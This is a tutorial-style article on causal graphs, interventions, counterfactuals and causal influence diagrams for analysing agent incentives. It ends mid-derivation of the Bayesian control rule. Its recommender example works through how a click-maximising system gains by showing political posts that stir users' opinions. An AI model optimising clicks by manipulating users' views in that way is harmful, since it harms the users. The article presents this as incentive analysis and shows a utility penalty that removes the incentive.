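# Causal influence diagrams and the intervention calculus for agents acting in an environment

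## What do a causal graph and an intervention say?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for variables, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and the utilities it tries to maximise, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Decision analysts have long drawn influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict how a machine learning system will behave once training has fitted it to an objective.

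The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the basic elements of the causal half of this subject in the 1990s. Its central device is the operator do(), which distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value. An agent makes things happen, so any statement about what it can achieve depends on this distinction. Defining the distinction exactly requires a graph, a set of equations and one operation on the equations.

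### Graphs and equations

In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without.

The variables are severity $S$, treatment $T$ and recovery $R$. Severity influences both treatment and recovery, and treatment influences recovery, so the arrows are $S \to T$, $S \to R$ and $T \to R$. This is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every link has a direction and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows straight into it. Its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

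Such a graph splits the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of values, into one factor per variable:

$$P(s,t,r) = P(s)\,P(t \mid s)\,P(r \mid s,t)$$

The chance that a patient is severe, gets the treatment and recovers is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. For any number of variables the rule is

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$. A graph together with probabilities that factorise along it is a Bayesian network.

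A structural causal model goes further and replaces each conditional probability by an equation. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, every variable in the graph is a deterministic function of its parents and of one noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. All the randomness sits in the noise. For the hospital, let $\varepsilon_S$ be a fair coin and let $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_R$ be two throws of a ten-sided die:

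- $S$ is severe if the coin $\varepsilon_S$ lands heads, and mild otherwise.
- $T$ is "treated" if $\varepsilon_T \le 8$ for a severe patient, or $\varepsilon_T \le 2$ for a mild one.
- $R$ is "recovered" if $\varepsilon_R \le k(S,T)$, where $k$ is 5 for severe and treated, 3 for severe and untreated, 9 for mild and treated, 8 for mild and untreated.

These equations reproduce every percentage above. They also specify the direction of causation, which ordinary algebraic equations do not. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl illustrates this with an equation that the geneticist Sewall Wright might have written in the 1920s, $y = \beta x + u_Y$, where $x$ is a disease and $y$ is a symptom. Algebra lets us solve it for $x$, but the result looks as if symptoms cause diseases. A structural equation is an assignment in which the right-hand side determines the value of the left-hand side.

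The model relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that each equation is autonomous, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. The second is that one variable has no direct influence on another unless an arrow runs from the first to the second. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger claim than including one, which only allows for an influence, possibly a weak one. Assuming independent noise is similarly strong, because it means that the graph omits no common cause of two variables.

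### Setting a variable

The intervention do($X=x$) replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into $X$ and keeps every arrow from $X$ to other variables. Pearl defines $P(y \mid do(x))$ as the probability of $y$ in the modified model.

In terms of the factorisation, the factor for $X$ drops out, and $X$ takes the value $x$ wherever it appears in the remaining factors:

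$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid do(x)) = \prod_{i:\,V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)\Big|_{X=x}$$

This is the truncated factorisation. It applies to combinations of values in which $X$ equals $x$; all others have probability zero.

Now compare seeing and doing in the hospital. An analyst with the records could compute the recovery rate among the patients who got the treatment. Because the doctors favour severe cases, 80% of the treated are severe, and the rate is

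$$P(R=1 \mid T=1) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

Only 20% of the untreated are severe, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. The treatment seems to lower the rate of good outcomes by twelve percentage points in the raw figures.

Under do($T=1$) everyone gets the treatment, and the factor $P(t \mid s)$, which carried the doctors' habits, disappears. What remains is $P(s)\,P(r \mid s,t)$. Summing over severity gives

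$$P(R=1 \mid do(T=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

$$P(R=1 \mid do(T=0)) = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55$$

So the treatment raises the recovery rate by fifteen percentage points. Both calculations use the same recovery rates within each group, but they weight the groups differently. Conditioning uses $P(s \mid t)$, the mix of patients who got that treatment, while do() uses $P(s)$, the mix in the whole population. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox.

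Observational data can also make a drug look helpful when it is harmful on average. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct a model in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Forcing the drug on everyone yields 25% survival, and withholding it from everyone yields 40%. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mostly to those with the resistance.

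A joint distribution alone is not enough to compute the do() figures. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues show why in their introductory post *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, using the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green when the sprinkler is on, and does so with probability 0.3 when it is off. The same joint distribution can be factorised with an arrow from sprinkler to grass or from grass to sprinkler. But if somebody switches the sprinkler on, green grass is certain under the first graph, while under the second its probability stays at 0.51. Cutting arrows to represent an intervention is therefore meaningful only if the arrows are causal. A Bayesian network whose arrows are causal is called a causal Bayesian network.

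A reader of the post objected that somebody must first decide how to divide the world into variables, and that an alien mind might divide it differently. The reply accepted that the variables form a frame of reference, but added that once there is a well-defined way to measure and set each variable, the effect of setting it is the same whoever does the experiment. That seems right, but the requirement that setting be well defined is a substantive one. If there are several ways to set $X$ to $x$ and they have different side effects, do($X=x$) has no single effect.

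Interventions need not fix a constant. A soft intervention replaces the equation for a variable by some other equation. Suppose the hospital adopts the rule "treat every severe patient and no mild one". Treatment still depends on severity, but by a new function. Recovery is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 that the doctors' old habits produced and below the 0.70 from treating everybody. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, also let the new rule draw on different parents from the old one. With $\mathcal{I}$ for the new rule and $pa^*_X$ for its inputs, the distribution becomes

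$$P_{\mathcal{I}}(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \mathcal{I}(x \mid pa^*_X) \prod_{i:\,V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

The ordinary, hard intervention is the special case in which the new rule always returns the same value.

### Reading independence off the graph

Adjusting for severity worked in the hospital because severity was the only thing, apart from the treatment's own effect, that linked treatment to recovery. In a larger graph, it is hard to judge by eye whether an adjustment is enough. The d-separation test checks whether the known variables block every path between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction, and there are only three local patterns to check along each path.

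In a chain $A \to B \to C$, knowing $B$ blocks the path from $A$ to $C$. For example, rain wets the road, and a wet road lengthens braking distances. If a driver already knows how wet the road is, knowing whether it rained doesn't help them predict their braking distance.

In a fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, knowing the middle variable blocks the path too. Low air pressure moves the barometer needle and brings storms. The needle is a good guide to storms, but it adds no information once you know the pressure.

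A collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, behaves in the opposite way. The path is blocked unless we know $B$ or one of its descendants. Pearl gives the example of two independent coins and a truthful witness who reports that at least one of them shows tails. Before the report, the second coin carries no information about the first. After it, if the second coin shows heads, the first must show tails, and if the second shows tails, the first is equally likely to show heads or tails.

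A set $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. It blocks a path if it contains the middle node of some chain or fork on the path, or if it excludes some collider on the path and all of that collider's descendants. If $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, they are independent given $Z$ in every distribution that factorises along the graph. Hammond and colleagues state the converse as well, that if $Z$ does not d-separate them, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such distribution. They may still be independent in others, because particular probabilities can cancel an influence that the arrows allow.

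With this test the hospital calculation becomes a general recipe. A back-door path from $X$ to $Y$ is one that begins with an arrow into $X$, such as $T \leftarrow S \to R$. If a set $Z$ contains no descendant of $X$ and blocks every back-door path, then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from records, without an experiment. When the noise terms are independent, the parents of $X$ are always a suitable set, so anyone who can measure what determined the action can compute its effect. Adding another variable to the set can introduce bias, because the variable may be a collider, and adjusting for it may open a path that was closed. If the hospital had not recorded severity, it could not use the formula. The more general rules of the do-calculus make it possible to compute the effect in some graphs with unmeasured confounders,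 but not all.

### What would have happened

Suppose a patient had a severe case, got the treatment and recovered. Whether she would have recovered without it is a counterfactual question. do() alone cannot express this question, because it concerns one patient we already know something about. Hammond and colleagues give Pearl's procedure for answering such questions in three steps.

1. Abduction: update the distribution of the noise terms on what was observed. She was severe and treated and recovered, so her recovery die showed 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each now with probability 1/5.
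2. Action: make the intervention, here replacing the equation for $T$ by "untreated".
3. Prediction: compute the outcome in the changed model with the updated noise. A severe, untreated patient recovers on 1, 2 or 3, so the answer is 3/5.

In symbols, $P(R_{T=0}=1 \mid S=\text{severe},\,T=1,\,R=1) = 0.6$, where $R_{T=0}$ is recovery in the model with treatment set to "untreated". If we knew only that a patient was severe, her probability of recovering untreated would be 0.3. The probability is higher for this patient because her recovery is evidence that her die roll was favorable, and the roll stays the same when the treatment changes.

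The answer depends on the equations in a way that no experiment can check. If we change one line of the model so that severe untreated patients recover on 8, 9 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, every probability in the hospital's records stays the same, and so does the result of every trial it could run. But the patient who recovered on a throw of 1 to 5 now has no chance of having recovered without treatment, where before the probability was 0.6. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme example with two models. In both, treatment leaves the recovery rate at one half, but a patient who took it and died would have died anyway in one model and would have lived in the other. They also prove that for almost all structural causal models, the full set of experimental results does not determine every counterfactual, just as observations do not determine every experimental result.

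The statistician Philip Dawid objected to giving such statements joint probabilities, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Pearl answers that each outcome belongs to its own modified model, and that "recovers if treated and dies if not" is an ordinary event, the set of noise values that produce recovery in the treated model and death in the untreated one. This makes the probability well defined, but it doesn't show which equations are true, so a counterfactual is only as well supported as the equations used to derive it.

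A nested counterfactual gives one variable the value it would have had under an intervention and lets only that change reach the outcome, as when Everitt and colleagues ask how often a user would click ($U$) on the default posts if the user's opinion ($O$) were what other posts, $d$, would have made it:

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) := U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon)$$

Association, intervention and counterfactual are the three levels of what the literature calls Pearl's causal hierarchy, and each level needs a richer model.

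| Model | Contents | Association: $P(y \mid x)$ | Intervention: $P(y \mid do(x))$ | Counterfactual: $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | graph and conditional probabilities | yes | no | no |
| Causal Bayesian network | the same, with causal arrows | yes | yes | not in general |
| Structural causal model | an equation for each variable and a distribution over the noise | yes | yes | yes |

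Averaging over the noise in a structural causal model gives a causal Bayesian network, so the structural model can be used to answer any question the network can. However, it requires deterministic equations, which are often hard to establish in practice.

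## How does the diagram mark off a decision from the rest of the world?

One of the hospital's equations describes the doctors' habits. An analyst can use that equation, but someone who still has to decide whom to treat can't, because they are choosing the rule for treatment themselves. A causal influence diagram therefore leaves the rule for a decision blank until the agent supplies one.

### The missing equation

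A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed acyclic graph in which some nodes are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are chance variables. Authors usually draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as diamonds or octagons, and chance variables as circles or ovals.

A CID is only a graph. To calculate anything we need a structural causal influence model (SCIM), a term that Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced. Everitt and colleagues define it as

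$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a CID whose variables each have finitely many possible values and whose utilities are real-valued. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of independent noise terms, one per variable, and $P$ is their distribution. $F$ contains one equation for every variable except the decisions.

The only formal difference between a decision and a chance variable is that a decision has no equation. Like a chance variable, a decision has a range of possible values and a noise term, and it can have parents and children.

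A policy supplies one. For a model with a single decision $D$, a policy is a function

$$\pi : \mathrm{dom}(Pa^D \cup \{\mathcal{E}^D\}) \to \mathrm{dom}(D)$$

where dom stands for the set of possible values. The function takes the values of the decision's parents and of its noise term, and returns a choice. The noise term is there so that the agent can randomise. Adding $\pi$ to the other equations gives

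$$\mathcal{M}_\pi = \langle \mathcal{E}, V, F \cup \{\pi\}, P \rangle$$

with $V$ the set of all variables. This is an ordinary structural causal model, so probabilities, interventions and counterfactuals all have their usual definitions in it. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected sum of the utilities.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sets out an earlier version of the framework. It uses conditional probabilities instead of equations, and again gives none for the decisions. These probabilities are enough to find the best policy, but not to answer counterfactual questions.

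### A recommender with two posts

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that shows a user either a political or an apolitical post, $D$. The post affects the user's opinion, $O$, and both affect whether the user clicks, $U$, which is the utility. The system observes nothing before it chooses, so the only arrows are $D \to O$, $D \to U$ and $O \to U$.

The numbers below are made up for illustration. A political post stirs the user's opinion with probability 0.5, and an apolitical post never does. The user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.5. The click rate for a political post is 0.3 if the user stays calm and 0.9 if the user is stirred. With a fair coin $\varepsilon_O$ and a ten-sided die $\varepsilon_U$, the equations are:

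- $O$ is "stirred" if the post is political and the coin lands heads, and "calm" otherwise.
- $U$ is 1, a click, if $\varepsilon_U \le k(D,O)$, and 0 otherwise. Here $k$ is 5 for any apolitical post, 3 for a political post and a calm user, and 9 for a political post and a stirred user.

There is no third equation. So the model gives no answer to the question of how likely the user is to see a political post, or how likely a click is overall. It does give the click rate for each choice:

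$$E[U \mid do(D=\text{political})] = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.6$$

$$E[U \mid do(D=\text{apolitical})] = 0.5$$

Since the decision has no parents, a policy is a choice of post, possibly a random one. Showing the political post with probability $p$ yields $0.6p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.1p$ clicks per user. This is highest at $p=1$, so the only optimal policy is to show the political post every time. Among users who stay calm, the political post gets fewer clicks per user than the apolitical one, 0.3 against 0.5. It gets more clicks overall only because of the users it stirs, so the example will be useful for asking what such a system gains by controlling opinions.

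### Choosing a rule and setting a value

In the recommender, adopting the policy "always political" leads to the same click rate as performing do($D$ = political), but the two operations are different. The policy supplies an equation the model lacks, whereas do() replaces one it already has. Suppose the system has adopted "always political", and an engineer then forces it to show an apolitical post. This is do($D$ = apolitical) in the model $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, and clicks fall to 0.5. If the engineer instead kept every user calm, that would be do($O$ = calm). The policy would stay in place and clicks would fall to 0.3.

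The difference is clearer when the agent observes something, because a policy is then a function of the observation rather than a single value. In the hospital example, we delete the doctors' equation and draw treatment as a decision, with severity as its parent and recovery as the utility. Severity has two possible values and the agent has two possible actions, so there are four deterministic policies.

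| Policy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.55 |
| Treat only mild patients | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 |
| Treat only severe patients | 0.65 |
| Treat everybody | 0.70 |

Setting treatment to a constant covers only the first and last rows. With $m$ possible actions and $n$ possible combinations of observations, there are $m^n$ such policies, and $m$ of them are constant. The doctors' old habits were also a policy, but a randomised one.

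### Arrows into a decision

An arrow into a chance variable shows an input to that variable's equation. A decision has no equation, so an arrow into it can only show the information a policy may use, which is what the agent knows when it decides. These arrows are therefore called information links, and some authors draw them dotted.

A policy need not use all the information available to the agent, so an information link represents only a possible influence on the decision. Under the policy "treat only severe patients", a change in a patient's severity changes the treatment, so the link from severity to treatment is a causal arrow like any other. Under "treat everybody", the same change has no effect on the treatment.

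An analyst can add or delete an information link without rewriting any equations, which makes it easy to compare what an agent could achieve with and without a given observation. An information link can't run from a descendant of the decision back to the decision, because that would create a cycle. For example, the recommender can't observe the user's response to a post before it has picked the post.

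### From influence diagrams to causal ones

Decision analysts used influence diagrams for years without giving the other arrows a causal meaning. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of the diagrams to the mid-1970s, when a single diagram replaced unwieldy decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, presents the diagram as a formal description that a computer can process and that people in all walks of life can easily understand. The paper circulated as a technical report from 1981, and copies were hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005, according to Horvitz (2005) in *From the Guest Editor*.

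In these diagrams, an arrow between chance variables meant that one was relevant to predicting the other, and a missing arrow meant a conditional independence. In 1986 Ross Shachter published a method for solving influence diagrams directly by reversing arrows and removing nodes until only the answer remained. Reversing an arrow is harmless when arrows only encode probabilities, but in a causal graph it changes the predicted effects of interventions, as it did with the sprinkler and the lawn.

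The term "causal influence diagram" goes back at least to 1994, when Heckerman and Shachter tried to connect the two traditions in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. They observed that decision analysts had avoided the notion of cause, largely because nobody had defined it precisely, and they defined it in terms of decisions. Under their definition, a decision causes a variable if, in some possible state of the world, different choices would give the variable different values.

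Heckerman and Shachter's example of a bet shows that a decision can affect an outcome without changing its probability. You bet heads or tails on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, your chance of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning. Yet on any particular toss, changing the bet changes whether you win. To rule out diagrams that omit such an arrow, they required that, given the values of its parents, every variable be the same whatever the agent decides. Winning meets this requirement only if the diagram has an arrow to it from the bet.

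A year later, Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, argued that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions but not for counterfactuals. For those they proposed a "canonical form", in which every variable that a decision can affect is a descendant of a decision and a deterministic function of its parents. The uncertainty moves into separate variables that no decision affects. When a doctor recommends a treatment, for instance, one such variable records whether the patient would comply, do the opposite, take the treatment regardless, or never take it. These variables play the same role as the noise terms in a structural causal model, and Heckerman and Shachter showed that Pearl's structural equations are a special case of their canonical form.

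Causation in their sense exists only downstream of decisions. If smoking is the only decision in the model, a person's genotype is not a cause of lung cancer, but it becomes one once the model includes a decision to alter genes by retroviral therapy. They didn't regard this as a practical weakness, since recognising a cause doesn't help someone who can't intervene.

Philip Dawid proposed a different construction in 2002, which he restates in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024). For an ordinary variable $A$, he adds a regime variable $F_A$, which can take any value of $A$ or the value "idle". If $F_A = a$, someone sets $A$ to $a$, and if $F_A$ is idle, $A$ arises naturally. The diagram therefore has a separate node for how the value of $A$ came about, and Pearl's $do(A = a)$ is written as $F_A = a$.

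The regime variable is a decision, so it has no probability. Dawid makes the same point about taking aspirin for a headache in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014). Whether I take the aspirin is up to me and so "does not have a probability distribution". How long the headache lasts has one distribution if I take it and another if I don't, and I only need to compare the two to decide.

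Later work extended the construction from constants to rules. In *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012), a regime variable can take a whole strategy as its value. A strategy may use information that played no part in the natural regime, so the influence diagrams in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) give the variable being set every parent it has under any of the regimes. The regime variable has only one arrow, which points to the variable it acts on.

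Dawid warns against reading a causal meaning into an arrow just because it is there. In the graph $F_A \to A \leftarrow B \to C$, the regime variable $F_A$ lets us express that $A$ has no effect on $B$ or $C$. But reversing the arrow from $B$ to $C$ would leave the graph's independences unchanged, so its direction has no causal meaning. It would have one if $B$ also had a regime variable. Accordingly, *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) equates a fully causal graph with an influence diagram that has an intervention node for every variable, and notes that this is a stronger assumption than influence diagrams generally need.

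Dawid's 2002 proposals also included a "functional influence diagram", with deterministic equations and independent noise. Everitt and colleagues credit it as the origin of the SCIM. Dawid is less keen on the equations than they are, because no data can identify the right set. This objection has force when picking a post, because the figures 0.6 and 0.5 are enough to make the choice without the equations. It has less force against definitions of incentives that rely on counterfactuals, but the uncertainty about the equations then carries over to those definitions.

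### Why the upstream arrows matter

In the CIDs of Everitt and colleagues, every arrow is causal. They note that earlier literature often required this only for the descendants of decisions. The weaker requirement is enough for advising a decision maker, who needs to know how to interpret the evidence and what will follow from each choice. Someone predicting an agent's behaviour also wants to know which changes upstream of the decision would alter it.

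Suppose the recommender could see the user's browsing history, which depends on the user's interests. The causal graph then contains interests → history → post. A decision analyst could reverse the first arrow without changing the joint distribution of interests and history, the optimal policy, or its click rate. But in the original graph, a change in the user's interests changes the history and can thereby change the post, while in the reversed graph it changes neither. Whether the system responds to the user's interests therefore depends on the direction of an arrow between two variables that the decision cannot affect.

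Everitt and colleagues point out that their results on which observations are useful also hold for non-causal diagrams, because those results only compare attainable utilities. But Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Miller and colleagues that inferring incentives in general is impossible without causal assumptions.

### Choices the modeller has to make

The mathematics doesn't determine which variable should be the decision. Everitt and colleagues relate the choice to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical workings and predicting it from its goals. A trained recommender is a fixed function from inputs to posts. An engineer who knew that function could use it as the equation for $D$, and the model would then contain no decision. Leaving $D$ without an equation makes sense if we want to predict which function training will produce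 and we expect that function to do well on the utility. That expectation is a hypothesis about the system that experiments can support or undermine.

The modeller must also decide which variables the agent controls. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, the doctor controls the recommendation, while the patient controls whether to take the treatment. Drawing "treatment taken" as the doctor's decision would wrongly imply that the doctor controls it, even if the patient does the opposite of every recommendation.

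A utility node stands for what the agent optimises, which may differ from what anybody wants. The recommender's designers would prefer it not to manipulate opinions, but its utility counts only clicks. One could include this preference by adding a second utility node with an arrow from opinion, with value $-c$ when the user is stirred and 0 otherwise. The political post then has an expected utility of $0.6 - 0.5c$ and the apolitical one still has 0.5, so the apolitical post becomes optimal once $c$ exceeds 0.2. The 2021 definition also forbids utility nodes from having children, but the 2019 definition allows it because the ban makes some situations awkward to model, such as Markov decision processes, the standard model of repeated decisions.

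Splitting utility into a sum is an assumption. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using the causal graph to guide the split. The value that $x$ adds to $y$ is $u(x \mid y) = u(x,y) - u(y)$. Under the proposed condition, given a variable's direct effects, the value it adds doesn't depend on anything else except possibly its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms and may trigger an adverse reaction, for which some patients have a risk factor. Once we assume that the reaction will occur, or that it won't, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of giving the drug. The condition presupposes that the graph contains every shared effect, such as a nasty side effect of taking a medicine with orange juice. Vassend offers it as a norm for rational preferences, so it seems most useful for eliciting what a person values. A trained system's utility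 is whatever its training objective computes, whether or not that satisfies the norm.

Decision analysts apply a "clarity test" to the variables in a diagram. A variable is well defined if a clairvoyant who sees past, present and future could state its value. "Cardiovascular status" fails this test, so in the 1994 paper Heckerman and Shachter replace it with the average diameter of the major coronary arteries, measured by angiography one year from now. "The user's opinion" also fails, and a modeller would have to replace it with something like the answer to a particular survey question.

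The description of an action also determines which arrows leave it. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving someone a large sum of money and telling them that it is stolen. If the person doesn't care where wealth comes from, this affects their happiness only through their wealth. For most people it also affects happiness directly, so the decision needs a second arrow, to happiness.

How finely to divide the world into variables depends on the question. A modeller could leave opinion out of the recommender diagram and draw just $D \to U$, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The optimal policy would be the same, but the model could no longer be used to ask whether the extra clicks come from stirring people up.

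## Why must an agent treat its own actions as interventions and not as evidence?

Suppose a new patient arrives and nobody has measured how severe her case is. In the records, 58% of treated patients recovered, against 70% of untreated ones. A doctor who reasons "if I treat her, she will belong to the group that recovers 58% of the time" will withhold the treatment. Withholding it lowers her chance of recovery by fifteen percentage points, the treatment's effect under do().

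The doctor has mistaken her own decision for a sign of severity. In the records, treatment is a sign of severity because earlier doctors considered how severe a case was when deciding whether to treat it. This doctor hasn't checked the severity, and prescribing the drug won't make the patient's case more severe.

Pearl distinguishes an act, which is behaviour seen from outside, from an action, which is an option someone is still considering. An act is a reaction with causes, so it is evidence about those causes. In a short verse in *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl concludes that the evidence an act provides about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose it. *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a chapter of *Causality*, argues that the main use of a causal model is to evaluate new actions and policies that nobody anticipated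 when building it. A deliberating agent may be considering such an action, since its reasons for acting may differ from those behind the data.

According to a theorem in Pearl's slides, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the sizes of the subpopulations. The treatment helps both severe and mild patients, so it must help on average. The doctor concludes the opposite because she calculates as if treating a patient raised the probability of a severe case from 20% to 80%.

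Some philosophers reject Pearl's rule for cases such as Newcomb's problem, where somebody has predicted the agent's choice. The cases below have no predictor, and an agent that breaks the rule in them gets wrong answers.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to three variables. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. $\Theta$ is the number of the box with the prize, $A$ is the box the player opens, and $O$ is what the player finds. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns the joint distribution of the three variables from the expert's games. The arrows are $\Theta \to A$, $\Theta \to O$ and $A \to O$, the same pattern as severity, treatment and recovery.

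The model predicts the expert well, even when $\Theta$ is hidden. Before the expert moves, each box has probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now we use the same model to play, still without showing it $\Theta$. To imitate the expert, it draws a box from $P(A)$, which amounts to tossing a fair coin. Say the result is box 1. Conditioning on this choice gives

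$$P(O=\text{prize} \mid A=1) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta \mid A=1) = 1$$

If the coin had picked box 2, the same calculation would have predicted with certainty that box 2 held a prize. But half of the boxes picked this way contain a frog. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when an agent mistakes its own action for evidence about the hidden state of the world.

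Under do($A=1$) the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out. The choice leaves the probabilities of the two arrangements unchanged, and

$$P(O=\text{prize} \mid do(A=1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In a causal influence diagram, an information link would run from $\Theta$ to the expert's decision but not to the imitator's. Every policy available to the imitator therefore makes $A$ independent of $\Theta$. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ describes a policy that the imitator cannot follow, so it does not belong in a calculation about the imitator's choice.

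If the imitator can see $\Theta$, conditioning on its own action $A$ does no harm. Knowing $\Theta$ blocks the back-door path $A \leftarrow \Theta \to O$, so $P(O \mid \Theta, A)$ equals $P(O \mid \Theta, do(A))$.

The correct answer also depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose a generous host waits for the player to pick a box and then puts the prize in it. The joint distribution is the same as before, but the arrow now runs from $A$ to $\Theta$, so do($A=1$) guarantees a prize in box 1. Ortega and colleagues include this reversal, which parallels the sprinkler and lawn example.

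### A second round, with noise

The error gets worse when the agent plays several rounds. In this example, the prize stays in the same box throughout, and the expert opens the right box with probability 0.9 in each round. The light is poor, so an agent looking into a box sees its true content with probability 0.8. The imitator opens box 1 and sees a frog.

Conditioning on both the choice and the frog gives these weights:

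- prize in box 1: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09
- prize in box 2: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

The probability that the prize is in box 1 is then 0.09/0.13, or 0.69. If we treat the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 disappear, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability is 0.20. A frog is evidence against box 1, but the conditioning agent ends up more confident in box 1 than it was at the start.

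Each agent then chooses a box using the expert's choice probabilities, averaged over its own beliefs. The conditioning agent opens box 1 again with probability 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65. The intervening agent opens box 2 with probability 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second choice is correct 41% of the time for the conditioning agent and 64% for the intervening agent.

Each failure makes the conditioning agent more confident in its delusion, because opening box 1 multiplies its odds on that box by nine and finding a frog divides them by only four.

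| Times the agent has opened box 1 and seen a frog | Probability of a prize in box 1, conditioning on actions | The same, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Ortega and colleagues simulate a similar game on a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers, called arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with 0.1. In one run of twenty pulls, the conditioning agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was the best. This agent treats its own pull as evidence that the arm is best, which multiplies the odds on that arm, relative to any other, by six. A missing reward only divides them by three, so the odds double even when the arm pays nothing. Of the three conditioning runs, one settled on the best arm and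 two mostly repeated a wrong one. All three intervening runs tried several arms and mostly pulled the best one by the end. Three runs of each kind are only a demonstration, but the failure is systematic because the conditioning agent updates the odds this way on every pull.

### The Bayesian control rule

In these examples we removed the action factors by hand. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive the general rule from an objective. They describe the agent and the environment as probability distributions over sequences $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots$ of actions and observations. Write $h_t$ for the history up to and including $o_t$. The agent supplies the probability of each action given the history, $P(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$, and the environment supplies the probability of each observation given the history and the latest action, $Q(o_t \mid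 h_{t-1}, a_t)$. Together, these determine the probability of every sequence.

The designer knows only that the agent will face environment $m$ with probability $P(m)$. For each $m$, the designer has an agent tailored to that environment, with accurate predictions and a suitable policy. The task is to build a single agent that behaves as much as possible like the one tailored to the environment it faces.

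Ortega and Braun measure the distance between two agents by relative entropy,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode symbols that come from $p$ using a code designed for $q$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. One natural plan is to add up the expected relative entropy from the tailored agent over all time steps, average over $m$, and choose the agent that minimises the total. The solution is the ordinary Bayesian mixture, which weights each tailored agent by

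$$w_m(h_t) \propto P(m) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid m, h_{\tau-1})\, P(o_\tau \mid m, h_{\tau-1}, a_\tau)$$

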